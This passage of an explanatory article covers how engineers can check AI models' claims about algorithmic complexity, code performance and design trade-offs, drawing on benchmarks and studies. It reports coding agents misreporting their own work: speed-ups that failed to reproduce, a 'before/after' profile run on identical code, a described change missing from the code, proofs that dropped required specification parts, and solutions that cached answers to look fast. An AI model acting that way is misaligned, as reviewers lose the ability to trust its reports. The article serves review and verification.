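The two-function program that Fang and colleagues print as an example has a similar problem. Its second function reduces each row of an n-by-m grid to a pattern of m bits, then compares every pair of distinct patterns. There are only 2^m possible patterns, so if m never exceeds 8, the function compares at most 65,536 pairs however large n becomes, and the program is linear in n. If m can grow, the program may be quadratic. The answer key lists "quadratic", but the prompt doesn't say whether m has a limit. The second function also uses the first function's result only as a threshold for comparing numbers, so that result can't make it slower in the worst case. Under the benchmark's own rule, this chain should probably have been excluded.

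It's harder to say how many of the 25 misses come from faults like these. Baik and colleagues raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score to 92.9% by training it on their labels, which would have been impossible if a fifth of the labels were wrong at random. But training can teach a model the annotators' conventions, including the odd ones. Because the dataset has thousands of solutions to only a few hundred problems, the model could also have learned each problem's label and repeated it, unless the researchers put all of a problem's solutions in either the training set or the test set. So the score rules out a lot of random error in the labels, but not systematic error.

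Chambon and colleagues' measured labels disagreed with a human reviewer's on 16% of 125 programs, which can serve as a rough estimate of the error rate here. At that rate, about 13 of the 80 single-function labels would be wrong. If GPT-5.6-Sol never matched a wrong label, it would have got 55 of the other 67 right, or 82%. Label problems could explain all 25 misses only if nearly a third of the labels were wrong or ambiguous, which seems unlikely. With a sample of 80, there is also a margin of error of about ten points either way.

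Label errors could also explain part of the fall on longer chains, because Fang and colleagues derived each chain's answer from the labels of its individual functions. If 5% of those labels were wrong, about 40% of ten-function chains would contain at least one wrong label, though not every wrong label would change the chain's answer.

### Counting operations without running the code

*Counting Without Running* (Bolet, Georgakoudis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could give actual operation counts instead of growth rates. Its benchmark, GPUFLOPBench, contains 577 kernels, small programs that run on a graphics chip. Models had to predict how many single-precision (32-bit) and double-precision (64-bit) floating-point operations each kernel would perform, given only the source code and the settings for running it. The researchers got the true counts by running the kernels with a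 profiler.

The two reasoning models, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, were almost exact on kernels where the source shows every operation, but on kernels that mix single and double precision, their single-precision counts were off by an average factor of about three million. When a program divides two 64-bit numbers, Nvidia's compiler adds a few 32-bit helper operations that don't appear in the source. The models gave a 32-bit count of zero, and the scoring method scores zero against a true count of three million as a three-million-fold error. The models made this same mistake about how the hardware divides nearly every time.

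A mistake like this doesn't change the growth rate, because each division adds only a limited number of hidden operations. But it can matter a great deal when two alternatives have the same growth rate and the engineer wants to know which does less work. The models were small, have since been superseded, and could not compile anything. An agent with access to the compiler's output could look up the extra operations.

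### Proofs by AI in complexity theory

Scores like these are hard to reconcile with what AI did in complexity theory in autumn 2026. The Quantum Insider (November 2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, reported that the startup Physical Superintelligence had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. According to the theorem, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), one of the conjecture's two namesakes, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof is certified by Lean and that human experts have gone through it and understood it. Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps.

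A research system built around a non-public Anthropic model produced the proof on the third day of a run, whereas the models in CodeWalk had at most five minutes and could not run anything. The conjecture also had an exact statement, so nobody had to guess whether m had a limit. Lean could reject a bad proof, but a reader has nothing to inspect when a model returns only the word "quadratic". A benchmark also records every miss, while the announcement of a proof leaves out any runs that failed.

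An engineer who asks a chatbot for an algorithm's growth rate and accepts the first line of the reply is working in conditions close to CodeWalk's. Asking for a derivation, letting the model run code and giving it a test that its answer can fail each bring the conditions closer to those that produced the proof, and none of these steps requires a research system.

### Fixing the variable and the case

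Before checking a bound, the engineer has to know what *n* stands for. An exercise in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 23* (2022) has a function that takes a whole number *a* and multiplies up to *a* consecutive numbers together. Students are told to assume that *n* = *a*, which makes the loop O(*n*). The same function can also correctly be described as taking exponential time if *n* is the number of digits in *a*, because each extra digit makes the loop about ten times as long.

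Programs with several inputs cause more trouble in practice. *Learning based Methods for Code Runtime Complexity Prediction* (Sikka, Satya and colleagues, 2019) presents an older set of labelled programs in which a program that takes O(n·m) steps is labelled O(n²). That kind of simplification would hide the tree's advantage over the hash table for the service with 10 million records. A range query on the tree takes O(log n + m) steps, where m is the number of records returned. Since m can be as large as n, a model that describes everything in terms of n alone could correctly call this O(n), the same as scanning the hash table.

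A complexity bound also depends on which case it covers. A worst-case bound covers the most steps that any input of a given size can require. An average-case bound is the mean over inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and it may not hold when real inputs are distributed differently. An amortised bound averages the total steps in a sequence of operations over the individual operations, and it holds for every sequence, without assumptions about probability.

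Describing a hash table's speed takes average, worst-case and amortised bounds. Lookup is O(1) on average but O(n) in the worst case. Insertion in a well-spread table is O(1) amortised, because a table that doubles in size whenever it fills up moves fewer than two records per insertion on average over its lifetime. But the moves come in bursts, and on the way to 10 million records, one insertion has to move about 8.4 million of them. At an assumed 10 nanoseconds each, that takes 84 milliseconds, so a service that must finish every request within 50 milliseconds would break its limit even though the amortised bound is true. A balanced search tree avoids these bursts, since each insertion takes O(log n) steps in the worst case.

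### Deriving the bound again

A growth rate is much easier to check when it comes with an argument, so the engineer should ask the model for the number of steps in each part of the code and check the list. This would have caught the error in the binary-search reply that Baik and colleagues printed, because anyone who reads "called once", "O(log n)" and "the rest is constant" can see that the total isn't linear.

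For a chain of functions, the list needs a column for the size of each stage's output. For example, a hypothetical job might look for duplicate orders by comparing every pair of records and sorting the pairs by similarity.

| Stage | Items in | Steps | Items out |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every pair | n | n² | n² |
| Sort the pairs by similarity | n² | n² log n | n² |
| Keep the 100 most similar | n² | constant | 100 |
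| Sort those by date | 100 | constant | 100 |

One of the job's two sorts dominates the total work, and the other adds almost nothing. An engineer who fills in the "items out" column will almost certainly notice this, and will also see that 10 million records make about 50 trillion pairs, so nobody should run the job in this form.

Library calls are worth checking separately because a short call can hide a lot of work. In Python, testing whether a value is in a list means searching the list item by item, while the same test on a set uses hashing. The code for both tests can be identical except for the variable's type. For this reason, CodeComplex explicitly required its annotators to count the work done by library functions.

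Asking the AI to derive the complexity again in a new conversation takes little effort and sometimes catches a mistake. But both conversations can start from the same wrong assumption about the input and reach the same wrong answer, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Looking for a bad input

A claimed upper bound is false if any allowed input breaks it, so it makes sense to look for such an input. For the hash table, this would be a set of keys that land in the same bucket.

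Suppose the table has 16,777,216 (2²⁴) buckets and chooses a bucket by taking the remainder when the order number is divided by 2²⁴. Suppose also that the company reserves the last ten binary digits of each order number for a branch code and has only one branch, number zero. Every order number is then a multiple of 1,024, so all 10 million records fall into just 16,384 buckets, about 610 in each. The O(1) average assumes well-spread keys, so it doesn't apply here. If each bucket is a plain list, a successful lookup examines about 305 records on average, compared with about 23 comparisons in the tree.

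Many libraries scramble the key before choosing a bucket, which removes this problem. The engineer can check for it by loading a sample of real order numbers and counting the records in the fullest buckets. If outsiders can choose the keys, the engineer should also consider that someone may deliberately choose keys that collide.

Models are useful for this search because their wrong suggestions waste little time. If a model proposes ten inputs that might slow the algorithm down and nine turn out to be harmless, the engineer has lost a few minutes. Finding no slow input is weaker evidence than finding one, because it shows only that these attempts failed.

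### Machine-checked proofs

When the algorithm is new and a mistake would be expensive, a model can write a proof and a program like Lean can check it. The engineer then doesn't have to trust the model's reasoning or follow all of it. The engineer still has to read the statement of the theorem, because the program checks only that the proof establishes that theorem, which may not be the one the engineer needs.

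In another part of CodeWalk, models had to complete proofs that Rust programs met their specifications, which state what the programs should do. They used a checker called Verus and had up to ten rounds of repairs. GPT-5.6-Sol completed 94% of the proofs for single functions, 35% for chains of three, and none for chains of ten. Verus had accepted 19 of its attempts on the chains of ten, but all 19 left out required parts of the specification, so they proved something about a simplified fragment. Only a further check, which restored the original specification, caught them. Fang and colleagues also rejected any proof that used commands such as "assume", which makes the checker accept a statement without proof.

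The same mismatch can occur with a correct theorem. "Expected lookup time is constant if the hash function spreads keys uniformly" doesn't cover order numbers that are all multiples of 1,024. A proof about the textbook version of an algorithm doesn't cover the library's version unless someone has shown that the two behave alike. The Aaronson-Ambainis theorem is about the number of data reads on most random inputs, so it doesn't establish what a quantum computer might gain on an input with special structure. An engineer should therefore compare the theorem with the design claim word by word, including the theorem's assumptions and its definition of a step.

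A simple choice between a hash table and a tree doesn't need a new proof, because textbooks already contain the proofs. Other decisions deserve checking in proportion to the harm a mistake would do.

### The doubling experiment

The simplest test that involves running the code is to time it on n items, time it again on 2n, and divide. If the time grows as n^b, the ratio is 2^b, which gives 2 for linear growth, 4 for quadratic and 8 for cubic. For n log n the ratio depends on the size:

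2n·log₂(2n) ÷ (n·log₂ n) = 2 × (1 + 1/log₂ n)

At n = 1,000,000, log₂ n is about 19.9, and the ratio comes to 2.10.

| Growth | Time at 2 million ÷ time at 1 million |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1.00 |
| log n | 1.05 |
| n | 2.00 |
| n log n | 2.10 |
| n² | 4.00 |
| n² log n | 4.20 |
| n³ | 8.00 |

The experiment is very good at catching a quadratic program that a model has called linear, but poor at telling n from n log n. Those two ratios differ by only 5%, and timings on a busy machine can vary by that much. Chambon and colleagues had the same difficulty on a large scale. Before they filtered out unstable cases, repeated runs of their software gave the same complexity class only 91.9% of the time.

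Linear and n log n growth are easier to tell apart over a wider range of input sizes. Going from 1,000 items to a million multiplies the time by 1,000 for linear growth and by 2,000 for n log n, a gap that noise won't hide, although a linear program may also slow down if the larger data no longer fits in the processor's fast memory. Counting steps instead of seconds also helps, because a counter that goes up by one at every comparison gives the same result on every run with the same input.

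In the running example, timing single lookups may not show much difference in how the hash table and the tree scale. Going from 5 million records to 10 million should leave the hash table's lookup time unchanged and raise the tree's by about 4%. The difference is clearer for range queries. If each query returns 1,000 records, doubling the data doubles the hash table's work but adds only one step to the tree's.

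The result applies only to inputs like the ones in the test. Testing the hash table with random order numbers will show its average case, but not what happens when every key is a multiple of 1,024.

### The break-even point for 10 million records

Correct growth rates alone don't determine which structure suits the service. To choose one, the engineer can count the steps each structure takes at the service's actual sizes, as follows.

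1. A lookup takes 1 step in the hash table. In the tree it takes about log₂(10,000,000), or 23.
2. A range query that returns 1,000 records takes 10,000,000 steps in the hash table, which has to examine every record. In the tree it takes about 23 steps to find the first record and 1,000 to read the results, or 1,023.
3. Each lookup therefore costs 22 steps more in the tree, and each range query saves 9,998,977.
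4. One range query pays for 9,998,977 ÷ 22 lookups, or about 454,000.

If p is the share of range queries, the average number of steps per query is (1 − p) + 10,000,000p for the hash table and 23(1 − p) + 1,023p for the tree. The tree therefore takes fewer steps on average when more than about one query in 450,000 is a range query.

| Share of range queries | Hash table, average steps | Tree, average steps |
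|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 11 | 23 |
| 1 in 450,000 | 23 | 23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,001 | 23 |
| 1 in 50 | 200,001 | 43 |

All four growth rates in the invented reply were correct, but its recommendation was wrong for a service where one query in 50 is a range query. The number of records returned hardly affects this conclusion. Even if a typical range query returned half the database, the break-even point would only move to about one range query in 227,000 queries.

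Steps take different amounts of time, though the calculation treats them as equal. Computing a hash takes longer than comparing two numbers. A scan may read memory in order, which processors do quickly, while a search down a tree jumps around in memory and often has to wait for data that isn't in the processor's cache, its small fast memory. The earlier estimate, which used invented latencies, put the break-even point at about one range query in 110,000 requests, four times the share given by the step count. But the log showed one in 50, about 9,000 times the step count's break-even share, so even a hundredfold error in that share wouldn't change the choice. If the log had shown one in 300,000, the two methods would have given different answers, and only a measurement could have settled the choice.

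The count also leaves out hash collisions, which slow hash table lookups. With the badly spread order numbers, a lookup takes about 305 steps instead of 1, so the tree needs fewer steps even if nobody sends a range query. Memory and writes are missing from the count too. It also can't show whether a scan of 10 million records finishes within 50 milliseconds, because that depends on how long a step takes on the service's own machines, which somebody has to measure.

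## Checking claims about measured performance

Whether a program can scan 10 million records in a hash table within 50 milliseconds depends largely on where the records are in memory. Suppose each record takes 64 bytes. If the records are side by side, the processor might read all 640 megabytes at 20 gigabytes per second, which takes 32 milliseconds. If they are scattered and the processor waits 100 nanoseconds for each one, the scan takes one second, which is 20 times the limit, even though both scans are O(n). The read speed and wait time are rough figures, but ordinary for a server.

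### Why the better growth rate can lose

When inputs are small, the constants that big-O notation drops can determine which algorithm is faster. Many standard sorting routines switch from an n log n method to a quadratic one for short lists, because the quadratic method does so little work per item that it is faster at that size.

Growth rates also leave out data movement. *PerfReasoning* (Zhao, Sankaralingam and colleagues, 2026) gives two plans for multiplying the same pair of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. Both plans do the same arithmetic, so counting multiplications would not distinguish them. But by the paper's calculations, the second plan accesses main memory 121 times as often as the first, while the first needs 15.5 times as much space in a small, fast buffer.

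Concurrency can cancel an advantage too. If every request has to hold the same lock while it uses a table, 16 processor cores serve requests one at a time. In *Below the Stopwatch*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues (2026) timed an AI agent's pull request (a proposed code change) meant to stop a program from waiting on its connections. The main thread waited 13% less, but the program made more than twice as many operating system calls and took 6.3 seconds instead of 4.3.

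The ranking can also change between platforms. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 study by Selakovic and Pradel in which 16% of 98 JavaScript optimisations slowed the program down on at least one JavaScript engine.

### What 2,260 pull requests reported

*How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compares the evidence that coding agents and people give when their pull requests claim to make software faster. The researchers collected 1.6 million pull requests, opened between December 2024 and June 2026, from 2,807 public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. They used title rules and a language model to pick out those about performance, then removed unusable ones. They kept all 1,130 of the remaining requests from AI agents and randomly drew 1,130 from people, matching the numbers week by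 week. They counted a request as coming from a person if it showed no visible sign of AI involvement.

Three language models then read each request and voted on whether it reported any validation and, if so, what kind. In this study, a benchmark is a timed or otherwise measured run of the code, and static reasoning is an argument based on reading the code without running it.

| | AI agents | People |
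|---|---|---|
| Reported some validation | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| Relied mainly on static reasoning (of those with validation) | 51.4% | 39.3% |
| Relied mainly on a benchmark (of those with validation) | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| Gave a performance figure (of those with validation) | 50.9% | 52.4% |
| Merged into the project | 54.4% | 73.3% |

Only about two in five of all the requests, from agents or from people, therefore had validation that included a number. The software that searched for these numbers missed some because it could not read screenshots. It also wrongly flagged some requests, as about one in eight of those it flagged contained only something like a memory limit.

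Few requests included figures for the downsides of an improvement. Caching and buffering usually use more memory to save time. In 96 requests of this kind, a benchmark or a profile (a record of where a program spends its time) supported a reported improvement in speed or data traffic. Only 29 of them also included a memory figure, and 17 reported worse memory use. Agents and people hardly differed on this.

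The gap between agents and people in benchmark use closed during the study. In the second quarter of 2025, benchmarks were the main evidence in 31.6% of agents' validated requests and 49.4% of people's. A year later the figures were 60.1% and 58.7%. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (Peng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), an earlier pilot, is therefore out of date as a description of agents. It covered 324 requests from agents and 83 from people, and found validation in 45.7% and 63.6%, respectively, of those that made a meaningful performance change. One agent in the pilot claimed a 7,400-fold speed-up but included no benchmark code, so readers could not reproduce the number.

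### Whether the changes worked

All these figures describe what the pull requests reported. Peng and colleagues did not run the code, and they warn that agents may have learned to imitate the look of a benchmark report without getting better at measuring performance. A merge doesn't confirm the reported performance either, because a project can accept a change without timing it.

Qi and colleagues did run the code from 23 rejected requests in which agents had reported a measurement. They counted a claim as reproduced if the improvement they measured was at least half of what the agent had claimed. Six claims passed, four passed in part and 13 failed. The median speed-up was 1.02, which is practically no improvement. One agent had claimed that its change would make a function two to seven times as fast, but on 1,000 inputs the new version took 2.5 times as long as the old one.

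Merged changes did better. Of the 30 that the researchers ran, 18 achieved the claimed speedup, three were faster but by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made the code slower. Fourteen of the 30 also behaved differently from the old code on inputs that the project's tests did not cover. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because the researchers chose merged changes that were easy to run and measured them more thoroughly.

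Sehgal and colleagues had an agent write a test workload for each request without seeing what the request claimed. Of 82 changes, 32 made the program at least 5% faster, 28 made no clear difference and 22 made it slower. In 21 cases, use of some resource, such as memory or processor time, got clearly worse. The results probably understate the benefits a little, since such a workload may miss the situation a change was meant for. Still, the share of changes that helped was far smaller than the share of requests that reported validation in Peng and colleagues' sample.

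### Static reasoning and measurement

Static reasoning works best when a change simply removes work, such as a calculation that the program did twice. People seem to make use of this, since in Peng and colleagues' sample they validated simple clean-ups less often than other performance changes (73.5% against 82.8%), while agents validated both at about the same rate. A team that measures every change equally is probably spending effort on changes whose effect was already clear.

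What the code alone rarely shows is how much of the running time a function accounts for. If a function takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole program becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law. A 7,400-fold speed-up in a function that takes 5% of the time makes the whole program only about 1.05 times as fast. Someone has to run a profiler, or at least a timer, to find p.

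In one case from Qi and colleagues, GitHub's Copilot agent changed a graphics program to store the results of repeated lookups. When a reviewer asked how much this saved in practice, Copilot replied that the gains were "much smaller than initially described". Copilot had correctly judged from the code alone that the lookups were redundant, but they took too little time to matter.

In Sehgal and colleagues' sample, 8 of the 14 changes backed by a benchmark were faster, compared with 12 of the 38 backed only by reasoning. That difference is in the expected direction, but 5 of the 6 changes with no evidence were also faster, so the groups are too small to show how often each kind of evidence is right.

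### Writing fast code and predicting which code is faster

Current models write reasonably fast code. In *PerfArena*, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) had 13 models solve 99 programming puzzles and write 10 longer programs in seven languages. Each model had one attempt per task in each language, and the researchers measured the 9,455 correct solutions on one machine. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best overall. On average, the other models' code took 1.1 to 1.6 times as long to run on the puzzles and 1.2 to 3.6 times as long on the longer programs. Models that cost more per solution did not generally write faster code.

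Even GPT-6 Astra's puzzle solutions took about 1.7 times as long, on average, as the fastest correct solution any of the 13 models produced for the same puzzle and language. PerfArena has no human-written code for comparison, but *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), a test of data-science code, does. Its human reference solutions scored 86.6% for efficiency, and the best of 16 models scored 73.6% on the tasks it got right.

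In a trade-off analysis, the model has to predict which of two designs will be faster before anyone runs them. Writing fast code doesn't require this ability, because a model can follow patterns that usually work without being able to tell how two good patterns compare on a particular machine. If it can run its code, it can also try ten versions and keep the fastest, without predicting which one that will be.

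Models have become fairly good at simple comparisons. In May 2025, *Can Large Language Models Predict Parallel Code Performance?* reported that models were at most 64% accurate at predicting whether calculation or data movement would limit a graphics program. Zhao and colleagues tested models from mid-2026, and the strongest correctly identified which of two plans moved less data or needed less buffer space 92.6% to 95.4% of the time.

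The task was harder when the models had to write a program that calculated the amounts. GPT-5.6 Sol got 85% to 88% of cases right at most settings, and every other model averaged below 45%. Asking a model to check and revise its program without running it hardly helped. Of 41 combinations of model and setting, 7 improved and 10 got worse. The correct answers in this test also came from an analytical tool instead of real hardware, so even the high scores don't show that a model can predict running times on real hardware.

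*GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) timed 480 kernels on a graphics chip and compared the results with models' forecasts from the source code. When Gemini 3 Flash ranked the kernels, the best one in its top-ranked group had on average 93% of the speed-up of the best kernel overall, across groups ranging from the top 1% to the top half. The model's stated confidence was a poor guide to which of its forecasts were right. An engineer with 50 candidate designs could reasonably use a model to choose ten to measure, but should base the final choice on the measurements.

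### A measurement procedure

A person or an AI agent can follow these steps, shown here for the service with 10 million records.

1. Write down what result would change the decision before running anything. For the service, that could be any request that takes over 50 milliseconds, or a 10% difference in median response time.
2. Build the workload from real use. Replay a day of the request log against all 10 million records, with the real order numbers and as many simultaneous users as in a busy hour. *BOXBOX* (2026), a system in which agents optimise software, follows the same principle, using real users' data instead of a project's own tests.
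3. Check that both versions give correct answers, including on requests that the author of the code never saw. A wrong program can be very fast.
4. Time one version against itself, to see how large a difference noise can produce. Then time it against a copy with a deliberate 10% delay, to see whether the test can detect one.
5. Run each version for a while before recording anything, so that caches fill and the language's compiler finishes optimising. Skip this only if users will often meet a freshly started program.
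6. Run each version at least ten times, in random order, on the same otherwise idle machine.
7. Report the median and the tail, meaning the slowest few requests. The 99th percentile is the time that 99% of requests stay within.
8. Record peak memory, processor time and running cost as well. Measure memory in separate runs, because tracking it can slow the program.
9. Repeat the test with a tenth of the data and with twice as much.
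10. Keep the raw timings, the scripts, the exact versions of the code and a description of the machine.

The fourth step is easy to skip. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) argues that if a benchmark can't reliably separate its own slow and fast reference programs, it may not reveal improvements in a model's code either.

Random order and repetition matter because measured times can vary widely between runs and between machines. Rua and colleagues submitted each program five times to LeetCode, a website that times solutions to programming puzzles. The longest time was typically 1.26 times the shortest, and in the worst case 8.5 times. In a 2019 study of cloud computers, summarised by Qi and colleagues, Laaber and colleagues could detect a 10% slowdown only when they ran both versions on the same machine in random order.

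A simple test is whether every run of one version beat every run of the other. If the versions performed equally well, this would happen by chance one time in ten with three runs of each, and about one time in 92,000 with ten.

Estimating tail latency takes many more observations than estimating the median. In a test of 1,000 requests, the 99th percentile depends on the ten slowest. The result also depends on how the test sends requests. In an earlier estimate, one insertion into the growing hash table took 84 milliseconds while the table moved its records. A test program that waits for each reply before sending the next request records only one slow request. But if real users send 10,000 requests a second and the table can't answer during the move, 840 requests arrive in that time, and about 340 of them wait longer than 50 milliseconds. The test should therefore send requests on a fixed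 schedule, whether or not earlier ones have finished.

### When the average improves and the tail gets worse

Suppose the engineer chose the tree, and an agent now proposes a cache that keeps recent replies in memory. The cache speeds up most requests, but the program occasionally stops to clear old entries. The agent reports that mean response time fell by 11% over 1,000 requests. These figures are invented for illustration.

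| | Tree | Tree with cache |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 985 at 2 ms | 985 at 1 ms |
| Slow requests | 15 at 10 ms | 15 at 60 ms |
| Mean | 2.12 ms | 1.89 ms |
| Median | 2 ms | 1 ms |
| 99th percentile | 10 ms | 60 ms |
| Peak memory | 1.2 GB | 2.0 GB |

The agent's figure is correct, and the median looks even better, since it halved. But the 99th percentile rose sixfold, and 1.5% of requests now exceed the mandatory 50-millisecond limit, so the cache can't be used unless someone fixes the pauses. The cache also uses two-thirds more memory.

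Users would notice the slow requests more than 1.5% of the time. If a web page needs 20 requests and the slow ones occur at random, the chance that a page load includes at least one slow request is 1 − 0.985²⁰, or about 26%.

A shorter running time can also hide an increase in processor time. In one request that Sehgal and colleagues measured, the running time fell from 2.60 to 2.28 seconds, but the program used 32 threads instead of 19 and 32% more processor time in total. On a server whose cores are already busy, the same change could easily make the program slower.

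### When the agent ran its own test

If the same agent designed the test, ran it and wrote the report, one mistake can affect all three. Qi and colleagues found a change to an add-on for Blender, a 3D graphics program, that made one test 57 times slower. The profile submitted with the change had used the same version of the code for both "before" and "after". In another submission, the described change wasn't in the code at all, so the old and new builds were identical byte for byte.

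A reviewer should therefore start by building both versions from the project's history and confirming that they differ. The reviewer should then run the agent's script unchanged on their own machine, once to compare the old version with the new one and once to compare the old version with itself. If the agent added a performance test, the reviewer should also run it on the old code, where it ought to fail. In several of the requests that Qi and colleagues re-ran, the new tests passed on the old code too, so they could not have detected the problem the change was supposed to fix.

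The reviewer then needs a workload that the agent didn't choose. A second agent can write one if it is given the code but not the claim. Sehgal and colleagues got a usable workload this way for 91 of 150 requests, at about 37 cents per request. Running both versions on the workload also lets the reviewer compare their outputs. Sehgal and colleagues found that the outputs differed in 42 of the 82 changes they analysed. Some of those differences were deliberate, such as new default settings, but the reviewer should know about them before accepting a speed-up.

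A very large speed-up is a reason to read the code. Rua and colleagues found four programs that were supposed to build and walk through binary trees but calculated the answer from a formula instead. All four passed the correctness test, and they ran 22 to 262 times as fast as the fastest program that did build and walk through the trees. Another 31 solutions stored answers from earlier calls, so repeating the same input made them look much faster than they were. A rule that flagged anything at least twice as fast as the typical solution caught only 13 of these, because in some groups most of the solutions used the same trick. Giving the program a new input on every call, in a newly started process, removes most of the advantage of storing answers.

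## Checking comparisons that weigh several criteria

Suppose the measurements rule out the hash table on its own because its range queries take longer than 50 milliseconds. The remaining designs for the service with 10 million records are the balanced search tree and a hash table with a sorted index beside it. The combined design is faster but needs more memory, and more timing won't show whether the extra speed justifies the extra memory. A model will usually compare the two anyway, often with a table of scores out of ten. To check such a table, the engineer has to ask where the scores and weights came from and what it leaves out.

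### The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method

Software architects had procedures for weighing one quality against another long before language models. *ATAM*, a report by Kazman, Klein and Clements (2000) for Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, presents one of them, the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method. The method brings together an outside evaluation team, the project's decision-makers and the stakeholders, meaning the people who will use, run or pay for the system.

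The team starts by turning vague wishes into quality scenarios. Each scenario describes an event, how the system should respond to it, and how to measure the response. For example, "the service should recover quickly" could become "when the server crashes in the busy hour, the service answers requests again within two minutes", which the team can test. The team groups the scenarios by the quality they concern in a diagram called a utility tree, and rates each one for business importance and technical difficulty.

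The evaluators then examine the design decisions behind each scenario. A sensitivity point is a decision that affects whether the system meets one scenario. A trade-off point is a decision that affects several scenarios. A risk is a decision that could cause harm if nobody deals with it.

Suppose the service saves a snapshot of its records to disk at intervals and logs every write in between. After a crash, it loads the last snapshot, which takes a minute, and then replays the logged writes at 100,000 a second. To recover within two minutes, it can replay at most 6 million writes, so at 1,000 writes a second the snapshots can be no more than 100 minutes apart. The interval is therefore a sensitivity point for recovery. If each snapshot also slows requests from 2 to 20 milliseconds for ten seconds, the interval is a trade-off point too. Snapshots every ten minutes shorten recovery, but they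 slow about 1.7% of requests, ten times as many as snapshots every 100 minutes. A default interval of one day that nobody has questioned is a risk, because recovery could take about 15 minutes.

*Experience with Performing Architecture Tradeoff Analysis*, by Kazman, Barbacci and colleagues, describes the aim as learning where design decisions affect a quality, so that the team can analyze and prototype those decisions further. It is also useful to ask a model which decisions affect which qualities. An engineer can test the claim that recovery time depends on the snapshot interval, but has little way to test a reliability score of 8 out of 10.

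### Copilot, students and architects

In *Supporting architecture evaluation for ATAM scenarios with LLMs* (2025), Capilla, Díaz-Pace and colleagues tried Microsoft's Copilot on this kind of work. Teams of six students on a software architecture course had spent four weeks evaluating a system for orders, payments and deliveries that was to be split from one large program into small services. The researchers dropped two weak teams, gave Copilot the reports of the other seven, and asked it for risks, sensitivity points, trade-offs and a choice of scenarios. In *Towards Supporting Quality Architecture Evaluation with LLM Tools* (2026), Capilla, Díaz-Pace and colleagues added a reference answer. Two of the researchers, with more than 20 years in the field, wrote it, and a third checked it. Neither paper names the model behind Copilot, so the results can be dated only to about 2025.

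Copilot produced more than the students of almost everything. In the published tables, it lists 33 trade-offs, compared with the students' 17, and flags 58 scenarios as risky, compared with their 47. Its choice of scenarios clearly differed from theirs in only 4 of 30 cases.

A longer list isn't necessarily better. Eight of the 33 trade-offs involved cost or usability, which the students were told to leave out, partly because they had no cost figures. The experienced architects found few risks, and the published excerpt of their answer lists only two across four qualities. Copilot suggested a risk for almost every scenario, whether or not it was critical, and the architects disregarded several. They considered Copilot's trade-offs similar to their own. Capilla and colleagues conclude that models are better than people at generating candidate risks, but not necessarily at evaluating them.

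That conclusion assumes that the architects were right, but parts of their reference answer are questionable. It calls 128-bit AES encryption a risk because it is "weak", although US government standards approve AES with 128-bit keys. It also gives the speed of AES with a 256-bit key as 7,500 bytes per second, perhaps because of a unit error. An ordinary server processor encrypts more than a gigabyte per second. At 7,500 bytes per second, encrypting 10 million records of 64 bytes would take almost a day. A model that disputed either entry would look wrong when compared with the reference answer.

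Severity ratings were no more reliable. On a scale from 0 to 3, the researchers rated one team's risk that encryption would slow the system down as a 1. Copilot, rating its own list, gave the same risk a 3. The right rating depends on how much data the business encrypts and how long its customers will wait, and neither number reflects those factors.

Copilot's answers also changed between the two papers. For one team, its 2025 list of sensitivity points included data security and updates to the running system. The 2026 list had neither, and instead included backups and automatic scaling. The students' own entries were the same both times, so the difference came from a change in the product or the prompts, or from chance. This variation can be useful when listing candidates. An engineer can ask the question several times and merge the lists, since reading a few irrelevant risks is better than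 missing a real one.

### Reasons that the experts didn't give

A model can also differ from experts because it writes more than they do. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, collected 100 architecture problems from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and the code-sharing site GitHub, along with the solution people chose for each and their reasons. They gave each problem and its solution to five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, and asked for the reasons. With a plain prompt, the models produced 63% of the reasons people had given, but only 28% of the models' reasons matched a human one.

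The human answers did not include 72% of the models' reasons. That 72% included 64% that the researchers judged correct and helpful, 5% too vague to assess, and only 3% misleading. People on a forum usually give fewer than three reasons, so any longer list will contain some that they left out.

That 3% amounts to about 14 misleading reasons per 100 problems, so up to one answer in seven contained one. The models were also told which solution had won, and with the plain prompt only 16% of their answers discussed any weakness in it. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo justified splitting a program into separate processes by saying it would use resources more efficiently, but left out the overhead of passing data between them. When the prompt asked for disadvantages as well as advantages, its answer included that overhead.

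A fluent justification is poor evidence for a design if the model was told the decision beforehand. Before filing the justification as the record of the decision, the engineer should delete any reason that played no part in the choice, even if it is true. Otherwise, someone who revisits the decision later may think it rests on an argument that nobody considered.

### Figures that contradict each other

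Some errors are obvious even without an expert's answer for comparison. In *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025), Topcu, Husain and colleagues had models write 52 passages of planning documents for Bulldog, a fictional unmanned ground vehicle that the US Defense Acquisition University created for teaching. A team of systems engineers had written the originals. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, both from 2023, and an unspecified version of Claude.

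The researchers first used a program called MAUVE to measure how closely the models' text resembled the experts', on a scale from 0 to 1. All three models scored near zero until the prompts specified a length for each answer. Their scores then rose to between 0.91 and 0.99, with Claude's the highest.

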